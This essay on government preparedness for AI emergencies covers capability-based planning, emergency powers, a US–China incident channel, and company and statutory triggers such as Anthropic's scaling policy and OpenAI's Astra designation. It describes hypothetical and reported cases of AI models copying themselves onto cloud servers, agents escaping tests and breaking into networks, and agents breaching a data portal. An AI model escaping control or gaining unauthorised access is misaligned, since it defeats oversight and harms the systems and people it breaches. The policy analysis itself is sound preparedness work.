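A law that lets officials shut down an AI model is little use if nobody in government knows which model to shut down. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. Somebody has to notice, and one agency has to take charge. That agency needs staff who understand what the model can do and the legal power to make the cloud company cut it off. It also needs a way to reach the developer and the government of any other country where the servers are.

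### What can wait until the day

The developer would have most of the information about the escaped model. Officials can ask for it in the middle of a crisis, but the company cannot produce logs it never kept. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that outsiders could also watch for odd behaviour in publicly available products, much as financial regulators watch trading before they inspect a firm's internal practices. Monitoring also has to continue through years in which nothing happens. Mengesha warns in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that without steady funding, monitoring shrinks to periodic check-ins that give no early warning.

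Somebody then has to interpret the information. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. The first hours of an AI emergency might look similar, but restoring the old version of a program would not stop an AI agent that was still breaking into systems. A government can borrow experts from universities and companies within days, but most won't have worked with the model in question, and those who have probably work for its developer.

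Naming a decision-maker is the easiest step to improvise, because a president can do it in an afternoon. Doing it in advance also takes little effort, and it avoids an argument between agencies that each think they are in charge. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, aid organisations agreed on a lead agency for each kind of relief, such as shelter or health. The United States likewise has a lead agency for each sector of critical infrastructure. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to choose a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and, where possible, the section or office within it.

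Legal authority is much harder to improvise. Even the bank rescue of 2008 took Congress two weeks, and a model that copies itself could spread in hours. Officials can use an old law for a new purpose, as they did when they used export controls to restrain two Anthropic models. But a company can challenge that use in court, and a cloud provider's lawyers may tell it to wait for the ruling before complying.

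Contact details for companies and other states are easy to find, but a working channel also requires both sides to agree on what their terms mean. Nuclear officials have a standard scale for rating incidents, and the International Health Regulations oblige governments to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. Mengesha points out that the institutions behind such rules built up trust over decades of practice, and AI officials may not have that much time.

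### Planning by capability

Defence planners have for years used capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do and doesn't require knowing which crisis is coming. Mengesha and colleagues adapt it to AI in three steps.

Planners first write a library of scenarios for four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, a small group using AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. For each class, they choose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether anybody intends the harm, whether access to the AI is widespread rather than concentrated, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and planners write one scenario for each combination, however unlikely it seems. If several scenarios fit a combination, they choose the most severe.

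This keeps planners from filling the library with whatever worries them that year. An American list of emergency capabilities published in 2007 was skewed towards responses to terrorism because 12 of the 15 scenarios behind it were about terrorism.

The next step is to list capabilities, each of which is a function applied to a target. "Contain" applied to "compute", for example, means being able to cut off the computers that run a dangerous system. The paper has 65 such pairs. Raters then take each capability through each scenario and answer three yes-or-no questions:

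- **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
- **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because there is no realistic substitute?

Raters also give two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (*E*) ranges from making no difference to changing the course of the crisis. Externalities (*X*) range from using only money and effort to causing severe harm, meaning harm that lasts for years or falls on people who faced little of the original danger. Raters write down their reasons before they score.

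Timing affects the scores, so raters divide each scenario into moments. They judge effectiveness at the earliest moment when a well-meaning government would know it should act and could reach the target. They also judge whether a government could improvise the capability at the last moment before delay makes things worse.

Finally, a decision rule turns the ratings into priorities. For each capability, the no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which the capability is applicable, *E* is at least 2 and *X* is at most 2. A capability with a higher count helps in more scenarios without doing severe harm.

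### A small example

Suppose a country is planning for AI-enabled cyberattacks. For simplicity, it considers only whether anyone intends the harm and whether one organisation or many have the AI, which gives four scenarios. A hostile state steals a company's model and uses it to attack the power grid from its own data centre. Criminal gangs use an open model to lock hospitals' files. One company's agents escape from a test and break into a payment network. Thousands of firms' shipping agents accidentally overload a port's booking system.

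Officials rate three capabilities. Each cell gives effectiveness and then externalities, and all the numbers are invented.

| Capability | Stolen model | Gangs | Escaped agents | Overloaded port | No-regret score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convene × agencies | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 4 |
| Warn × the public | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 2 |
| Cut off × cloud servers | Not applicable | 1, 2 | 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 1 |

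A cut-off order can't reach the hostile state's own data centre, and it barely slows gangs who have copies of the model elsewhere. It stops the escaped agents, though the cloud company's other customers lose service for a day. It would also clear the port's booking system, but only by shutting down thousands of innocent businesses, so that scenario doesn't count as a success.

The no-regret rule ranks convening agencies first and the cut-off order last. A government that cared only about stopping a crisis outright would require *E* to be 3, and only the cut-off order would score.

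The no-regret rule also does not account for whether a government could improvise a measure when needed. Any competent government can warn the public without much preparation. The country should therefore spend its money on convening agencies and on the power to cut off servers, even though public warnings rank second. The term "no-regret" is also slightly too strong, since the customers who lost service for a day would be worse off.

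### What the pilot found

Mengesha and colleagues tried the method in the summer of 2026. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and rated each at most twice. The paper describes four classes of eight scenarios each, which makes 32, but gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. They present the results as an illustration, and it would be a mistake to base funding decisions on them.

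In the pilot, 12 of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was widest for loss of control (62%) and seizures of power (57%). It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), probably because governments already have health agencies and cyber centres that can do some of the work.

Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every decision rule. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could therefore begin with these before agreeing on how much risk to accept. But the rules agree partly because of how they are defined, since any scenario that counts under the stricter versions of the no-regret rule also counts under the rule itself. Mobilising institutions is also rarely enough, as it was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, compared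 with 32% for containing a deployed system.

The most worrying result is that some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 ready only 28% of the time. Real responses are probably less likely to fail because of one missing capability, since people find substitutes that the raters didn't think of, but detecting an escaped model still does little good if the government has no power to stop it.

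The pilot also found that governments preparing for scenarios that threatened human existence needed only four capabilities beyond those for global catastrophes: containing compute, models, deployments and infrastructure. In one scenario, "Winning the AGI Race", none of the rated capabilities was indispensable, so either the list was missing something or emergency response is the wrong tool for that problem.

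### Ranking risks by likelihood

Most governments prepare by asking which disasters are likely and how bad they would be. Britain's public risk register, for example, is based on a National Security Risk Assessment that works this way. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and anything judged less likely than once in 100,000 years. It also treats AI as a chronic pressure rather than a possible sudden emergency. At the recent rate of progress, AI can improve enough in two years that planners would be assessing a much weaker technology than the one they will have to deal with.

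They also point to influenza. A flu pandemic topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't anticipate a disease that people spread without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. Mengesha and colleagues go too far in saying this made the response ineffective, since Britain was vaccinating people by December 2020. But they are right that the plan didn't fit COVID-19, even though the register had ranked roughly the right kind of disaster first.

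Planners could have ranked pandemics first and prepared for several kinds, so this failure isn't really an argument against estimating likelihoods. With three axes, they would have found the right scenario only if somebody had made spread without symptoms one of the axes or had happened to write it into a scenario. The surprises a library can contain depend on the choice of axes, and Mengesha and colleagues admit that a different team would have chosen differently.

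A scenario library that leaves out likelihoods can still imply them. If every scenario counts equally, a library with twice as many cyber scenarios as biological ones gives cyber twice the weight. Mengesha and colleagues checked their scenarios against five possible worlds of 2030 described by the UK Government Office for Science. Every scenario fitted at least two of the worlds, but most suited "Take-off" better than "Slow Burn". Somebody who expects slow progress, as Ramez Naam does, could fairly say that the library is weighted towards faster progress.

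A government can use both methods, and Britain has started to. Its National Capabilities Assessment tests what the state can do in an emergency. The 2026 round covered all 23 of the government's response capabilities, and for the first time officials had a team look for weaknesses in the results. However, no British body is responsible for working out which capabilities the government would need across departments in AI emergencies.

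### Chatham House's recommendations

Wilkinson and colleagues' case studies for Chatham House suggested that crises mostly activate existing institutions. The team recommends that governments begin with treaty text. Negotiators would draft modules in quiet times, then pick the ones that suit a crisis when it comes. Governments would first settle each module's scope, main duties and wording, and plan to enforce it through existing bodies. They could leave enforcement details, cost sharing and limits on sovereignty until later.

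Their precedent is an American-led draft to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases used in cooling, under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. The draft was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, which shows that a draft can remain usable for years. But no disaster produced that agreement, and the negotiators had a successful treaty to amend. Frontier AI has no such treaty. The questions the modules postpone are also the hardest. If China won't accept inspections, a module without them may save weeks of drafting but still leave the main dispute unresolved.

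Governments can make some preparations without a treaty. For instance, the Financial Stability Board already has arrangements for coordinating in a crisis, and Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending them to financial shocks caused by AI.

Wilkinson and colleagues would also give the AI safety and security institutes formal duties in a crisis, along with more money and staff close to the centre of government. The institutes already test models together and have agreements with developers that give them access other public bodies lack. Their international network would also host rapid-response teams, starting with countries that already share intelligence, such as the Five Eyes.

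This would build on existing institutes, but they were set up to test and advise. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock were still asking Congress to give the American institute a basis in law. A crisis role could also damage the institutes' ordinary work, since developers may show less to a tester that can order a shutdown. It would be safer for the institute to diagnose the problem and for another agency to order any shutdown.

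Those orders would come from contingency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions. Governments could then demand data quickly, temporarily restrict a system's operation and alert other countries. AI companies have their own thresholds, but these trigger only the companies' own measures. Mengesha and colleagues add that the thresholds differ widely between developers, and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a model has crossed one.

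Mengesha proposes a public registry to deal with part of this. A public authority would publish scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would then file what they would do in each, what would make them act and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check these plans for gaps and conflicts. It could reward good plans with easier access to government contracts or public computing power. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

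The argument for the registry comes partly from experiments on climate cooperation. When players didn't know where a catastrophic threshold lay, cooperation collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate, because nobody could count on the others. The registry might help by letting participants see each other's plans. But companies have reasons to resist it, because ambiguity gives them room to bargain with regulators and rivals. The bond has a familiar problem too, because somebody would have to prove that the condition for acting had been met.

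### The US–China channel

Wilkinson and colleagues' last recommendation for governments short of time is a diplomatic back-channel like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create one for AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced it on the 25th, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit, along with a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirms both agreements from the Chinese side, though it calls the second a dialogue on AI.

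Officials have since said more about their hopes for the channel than about how it will work. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

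Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the dialogue's next round.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says the US and China each still need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and each would probably need technical staff for the job.

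The Hugging Face breach shows how much these details matter. For the first five days after it became public, the US government could have told Beijing only that an unknown intruder had used AI agents. No federal law on frontier AI required OpenAI to report anything.

The threshold for an alert matters just as much. Triolo thinks an alert might be due whenever an AI agent gets unauthorised access to internet resources in either country, which would include the breach. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, which would probably exclude it. A channel between the US and China would not have warned Australia, which, VOA reports, later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

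The channel may also depend on how well the two countries get along. Officials prepared the November dialogue within the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Two Chinese ministries objected to the US Commerce Department's rule on renting chips remotely, which came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The meeting went ahead, and Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That is mildly encouraging, but Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

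Secrecy is another obstacle, because a government that reports a dangerous flaw in its best model reveals it to its main rival. Washington and Beijing could start with messages that reveal nothing, as operators of the Moscow–Washington hotline did when they tested it every hour, often with passages from literature. Such messages would fit the advice in *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency.

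### Abuse of emergency powers

A government with the power to cut off an escaped model could also use it against a political opponent's website or an AI company the president disliked. Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers out of their programme for this reason. Capability-based planning can't show whether they are right, because its raters assume that the government acts in good faith. That assumption is especially problematic in scenarios where a small group uses AI to seize power, since that group might already be running the government.

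Wilkinson and colleagues propose outside scrutiny, limits set by courts and strict transparency for contingency powers. These are sensible protections, but their paper doesn't put a time limit on emergency orders. A stricter law could make each order lapse after a few days unless a judge approved it, and after a few weeks unless the legislature voted to extend it.

How well an expiry date limits a power depends on who can extend it. American presidents can renew a national emergency each year alone, and they renewed the one declared over Iran in November 1979 for more than forty years. A legislature can also renew a power without looking at it closely. Congress repeatedly extended section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, and it did not end the bulk collection of phone records until two years after Edward Snowden revealed it. Expiry dates therefore work much better if, before the vote on renewal, officials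 have to report how they have used the power.

The law can also keep the power narrow, because officials who need to stop one system for 72 hours don't need authority over every data centre in the country. But a narrow power may not cover an unexpected crisis. Drafters can reduce that risk, though not eliminate it, by writing separate powers for data requests and shutdowns, with much tougher conditions for shutdowns.

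### Capture, cuts and untested plans

A standing body needs the AI companies' cooperation and hires from the same small group of experts as they do, so its staff may come to see problems as the companies do. Mengesha proposes that an independent technical panel with rotating members choose the registry's scenarios and write the rules for auditing plans. Rotation makes it harder for a company to cultivate one powerful official, but doesn't help much if every candidate has worked for the same few developers. Publishing the scenarios would let outsiders see what the panel had left out.

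Politicians can also weaken or redirect these bodies. In 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Preparedness is easy to cut because its benefits are spread across society and arrive only in a crisis, while the costs fall on particular budgets every year.

A statute makes a body harder to abolish, but a legislature can still cut its funding. Being useful day to day probably protects it better. An institute that tests models for several departments has allies in all of them, unlike a team that only waits for an emergency. The risk of cuts is also a reason to favour cheap measures, such as naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis, because they have little funding to lose.

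Plans can also remain in place even when they don't work. The scenarios behind the American capabilities list date from the mid-2000s, and they kept shaping it long after the threats had changed. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend exercises in which officials and companies rehearse a crisis, including how they would explain it to the public. An AI exercise should also cover the end of the emergency. One participant could play a company that challenges a shutdown order in court, and the officials in charge could practise handing back their powers.

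Exercises help only if someone acts on the results. In October 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The report concluded that the country's plans and capability weren't sufficient for a severe pandemic, but much of the work it recommended was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. A parliamentary committee could have asked ministers every year which faults they had fixed.

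## Triggers, review dates and keeping measures in force

Officials usually apply a law in a different political climate from the one in which legislators passed it. If Congress passed the incident-reporting bill in 2027, companies might not file their first reports until 2029, after a presidential election, and the models in those reports would be several generations newer than those of 2027. Drafters can allow for this by making a duty depend on a condition, letting an agency adjust the details, postponing the start date, or having the law expire or come up for review.

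### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment fixes in advance which action follows when a model crosses a stated threshold. For example, if a model can carry out a complete cyberattack without human help, a law might require its developer to move the weights to a specially secured data centre. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, such a rule settles who acts and how without the need to predict when. It can also win votes from people who disagree about the pace of AI, since a sceptic who expects no such model for twenty years gives up little by agreeing. The agreement becomes harder to maintain when the threshold is close and compliance starts to cost money.

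Someone has to run the tests and interpret the results. Because tests happen at intervals, the trigger also has to be set below the dangerous level. If a developer tests its models every six months and time horizons double every four, the time horizon could be 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as long by the next test, so the trigger should be at roughly a third of the dangerous level. Anthropic's early policy included a sixfold buffer of this kind. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of testing wasn't yet advanced enough to determine how large a buffer should be.

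### Capability, deployment and social effect

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask which kind of event should trigger which kind of policy. They disclose that language models did most of the drafting while the researchers directed and checked it.

Some argue that security measures should take effect as soon as somebody demonstrates a dangerous capability. A model that can help design a pathogen is a danger once it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Governments therefore need access to models before release and staff who can test them.

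Deployment, meaning that people use a system, is a more natural trigger when the harm depends on how many people the system reaches. Doug Fiefia's failed Utah bill included a trigger of this kind. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill's duty to publish a child protection plan applied to chatbots that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access.

For policies like retraining and unemployment insurance, Sarma and colleagues prefer to wait for measurable social effects, such as lost jobs or falling wages. A government still has to start preparing before those effects appear, because it needs years to set up the programmes and find the money.

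They warn against treating any of these indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI models have passed professional exams and beaten benchmarks meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. They would instead use triggers to make officials reassess their plans, for instance when AI systems can complete multi-week software projects alone or have substantially automated more than half of AI research.

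The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because no government had promised to act when a model passed an exam. AI companies had promised to act when their models reached certain thresholds, so what they did as their models approached those thresholds is a fairer test.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. The original text, as quoted by PC Gamer, committed Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the pledge as also covering deployment.

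Some of this worked. To meet the ASL-3 standard, which mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic built classifiers that block dangerous material. It activated the standard in May 2025, although it says it often couldn't tell in such cases whether a model had definitely crossed the threshold. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within a few months of the first policy.

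Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high. A longer laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company probably couldn't meet the highest security standards without help from governments and competitors.

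The new policy requires Anthropic to delay development in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards, Anthropic must match them before continuing. The policy doesn't require a delay in the most worrying case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic argues that pausing alone in that case would let the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace.

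thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. Anthropic can reply that it hadn't reached the higher levels whose requirements it gave up. But a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic could rewrite this one before then. Its chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust set up to represent the public interest.

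Smaller amendments had already followed the same pattern. Anthropic overran a three-month testing interval by three days, then changed the interval to six months, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). In the month it activated ASL-3, it also narrowed the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security had to stop. It gave a plausible reason each time, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether it was correcting the policy or weakening it.

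On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, although no binding trigger required it to. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei as saying he might extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January." The delay is evidence that a company with discretion may use it cautiously. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had gone public eleven days before the announcement, so shareholders were watching too. However, nobody outside Anthropic can say what level of progress would satisfy it.

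### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also needs adequate safeguards during development. A group of company leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

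OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built a new test from 20 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model and also used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

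Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI could have used the vague wording to avoid the designation, but it applied the designation.

The consequences were real but limited. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and tightened its controls. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned users that the new safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. But OpenAI had restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, four days before the announcement, after deciding that its own new security requirements were in place. OpenAI itself also decided that Astra was safe enough to release.

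The threshold only partly explains OpenAI's caution. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the Hugging Face breach and the Astra findings as reasons for stronger safeguards, and the company dates its two-week training pause from the breach. Without that public embarrassment, OpenAI might have applied the same threshold less strictly. The framework seems to have given the company a procedure to follow when it already had other reasons to be careful.

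Anthropic and OpenAI both added safeguards before they were certain that a model had a dangerous capability. A law could require this by making safeguards mandatory as soon as a developer can't rule out such a capability. That would put the burden of proof on the company that knows the model best. But as Anthropic found with biology, it may become impossible to rule out the danger for any new model. The trigger would then apply to all of them and no longer help officials decide which needed the most attention.

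### Voluntary and statutory triggers

A company can change a voluntary trigger in weeks, which helps when a test stops working, but it can drop the trigger just as quickly, and its competitors never have to adopt it. A statutory trigger covers every developer that meets its definition and can carry a penalty. To apply it, the government needs access to evidence inside the companies and staff who can judge that evidence, and a company may challenge the government's decision in court.

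To slow down AI that improves its own successors, Anthropic intends to try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on future models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The voluntary wait is presumably shorter because Anthropic could lose ground to competitors that aren't bound by the same rule.

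The waiting period is one of five principles for legislation that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed the same day. Developers would also have to assess risks before training or internal use, accept independent tests and give evaluators the same access as employees. Under the fifth principle, an if-then rule, the authorities could block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, regulators could also block a model when tests showed an unacceptable risk. Amodei's outline doesn't yet settle who would set the limits or how to measure whether safeguards had kept pace, and the Anthropic and OpenAI cases suggest that these are the hardest parts.

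California's SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can face a penalty for breaking it, but may rewrite the framework if it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic handles these legal duties in separate compliance documents, so California can't necessarily enforce the promises in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Even so, a developer that abandons a commitment covered by the law must say so publicly within 30 days, and legislators could respond.

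### Letting an agency move the threshold

Legislators can also set the duty themselves and let an agency update the threshold that triggers it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can change that figure without a new law, but the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable as models above it.

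An automatic formula would avoid relying on the Commission's judgement, but it would need a reliable estimate of progress. Suppose a law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lowers that threshold each year as algorithms improve. According to the range Barnett cites, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 a year. After three years, the right threshold would be between about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁰. The lower figure is below the usual estimates for GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. No legislature could choose the correct formula in advance, so somebody has to review the evidence and set the threshold.

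A hostile government can use the same power to loosen the rule. It could raise the threshold until the law covered no models, which would attract much less attention than a repeal. A statute can make this harder by requiring the agency to publish its evidence and consult before each change. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, US courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law, so Congress would need to state plainly that the agency may redefine "frontier model".

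### Delayed start dates

A delayed start lets legislators vote while a window is open and gives companies and regulators time to get ready. Legislators choose the date in advance, so nobody has to prove that a model has become dangerous before the duties begin. But opponents get a second chance to fight the law before anyone has complied with it or benefited from it.

The EU's duties on high-risk AI, which cover uses such as hiring, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them because the technical standards that companies needed weren't finished. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. The Commission wanted the duties to begin once the standards were ready, or by a final date at the latest. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The National Law Review reports that the change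 came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Most of the duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

The delay was partly practical, because companies could hardly follow unfinished standards. But Europe had also become more worried about competitiveness, and people who disliked the duties could cite the missing standards as a respectable reason to postpone them. If governments had funded the standards work properly in 2024, opponents would have had to argue against the duties directly.

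Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect in its original form. Legislators first postponed it from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged it in court. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

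Drafters can reduce this risk by having a small, useful requirement take effect straight away. The incident-reporting bill could require developers to register and name a contact within 60 days, and to submit full reports later. Opponents would then have to interrupt a working system, and the agency would have a reason to hire staff before the next election.

### Expiry and review clauses

An expiry clause forces a later legislature to decide whether a law is still worth having. It can win over hesitant members, since they are agreeing only to a trial. But supporters have to find the votes again, and a useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits.

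The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats. It had broad support but expired on 30 September 2025, as Congress failed to agree on a budget and the government shut down. Congress revived it in November, at first only until the end of January. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that a House discussion draft from June, the Great American AI Act, would have extended it through fiscal 2035.

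Congress let Section 215 of the PATRIOT Act expire in March 2020 because the House and Senate couldn't agree on terms. An expiry date gives legislators an occasion to weigh the evidence, but they may miss the deadline without deciding whether to keep the measure.

The June draft would also have ended preemption after three years, which is better for states than a permanent ban. But if time horizons double every four months, three years is nine doublings, so they would be about 500 times as long by the time states could respond. Broadband Breakfast reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, predicting that the technology industry would use it in court to strike down state measures.

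A review clause keeps the law in force while somebody reports on whether it works. SB 53, for instance, requires a California department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether the state should change its definitions of frontier models and developers. Review clauses fail when nobody has to act on the report. A legislature can guard against this by requiring itself to vote within a fixed period, although a later majority can usually change that rule.

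### Three attempts to undo AI rules

The American and European attempts to undo or delay AI rules since January 2025 targeted different kinds of measure. The table compares them.

| Target | Method | Had it taken effect? | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's 2023 executive order | Trump revoked it with another order on 20 January 2025 | Yes, for nearly 15 months | The testing institute, with a new name and focus |
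| EU duties on high-risk AI | The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 | No | The same duties with later dates; the rules on general-purpose models |
| State AI laws | A proposed ten-year moratorium in 2025, then an executive order in December | Some had | Most of the laws; Colorado replaced its own |

Trump needed only a signature to revoke Biden's order. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule requiring developers to submit regular safety reports, but hadn't finalized it when Biden left office. A new administration can repeal a final rule too, but it normally has to publish a proposal, consider comments and defend its reasons in court. The testing institute survived, probably because it already had staff, agreements with developers and work that the new administration found useful.

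After the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, Trump tried to get a similar result without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that would treat a law like Colorado's as preempted wherever it conflicted with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, and no court had settled the question by late November.

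The pressure had some effect despite its legal weakness. Colorado retreated before any court had ruled, and a White House letter helped to stop Fiefia's bill in Utah. SB 53, in force since January 2026, stayed in force. The contrast supports starting early, but other differences could also explain it. SB 53 was much narrower and had industry support, while Colorado's governor had doubts about his state's law even when he signed it in 2024. The December order is as easy to revoke as Biden's was, so companies can't rely on it for long.

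Industry's best argument for a single federal standard is that different state rules are expensive, especially for small companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the industry group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but that figure depends on the group's assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI. Pressure for a single standard will probably grow. Lau and colleagues note that Democrats took full control of six more states in November, and many of their candidates had promised to act on data centres or digital surveillance.

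Trahan's plan to leave stricter state laws in force would create plenty of room for legal disputes over which laws are stricter. If a state requires annual audits and federal law requires continuous monitoring, it isn't obvious which protects people better, so the statute would need to specify who decides.

### Why some reforms last

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the political scientist Eric Patashnik studied what happened to major reforms after Congress passed them. He argues that reforms can still fail after passage, but tend to last if they change the institutions that could undo them and give people reasons to defend them. They last longer still if companies and other groups invest on the assumption that the reforms will continue.

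Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and later abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled fares and routes. Airlines built new networks around large hub airports, and new carriers entered the market. Reversing deregulation would have meant recreating the agency and forcing companies to abandon their investments.

The Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act of 1988 had none of these protections. It gave older Americans better insurance against large medical bills, paid for partly by a surcharge on those who were better off. Many of the people charged already had private insurance, and the surcharge began before some of the new benefits did. The act had passed with large majorities, but Congress repealed most of it within 17 months.

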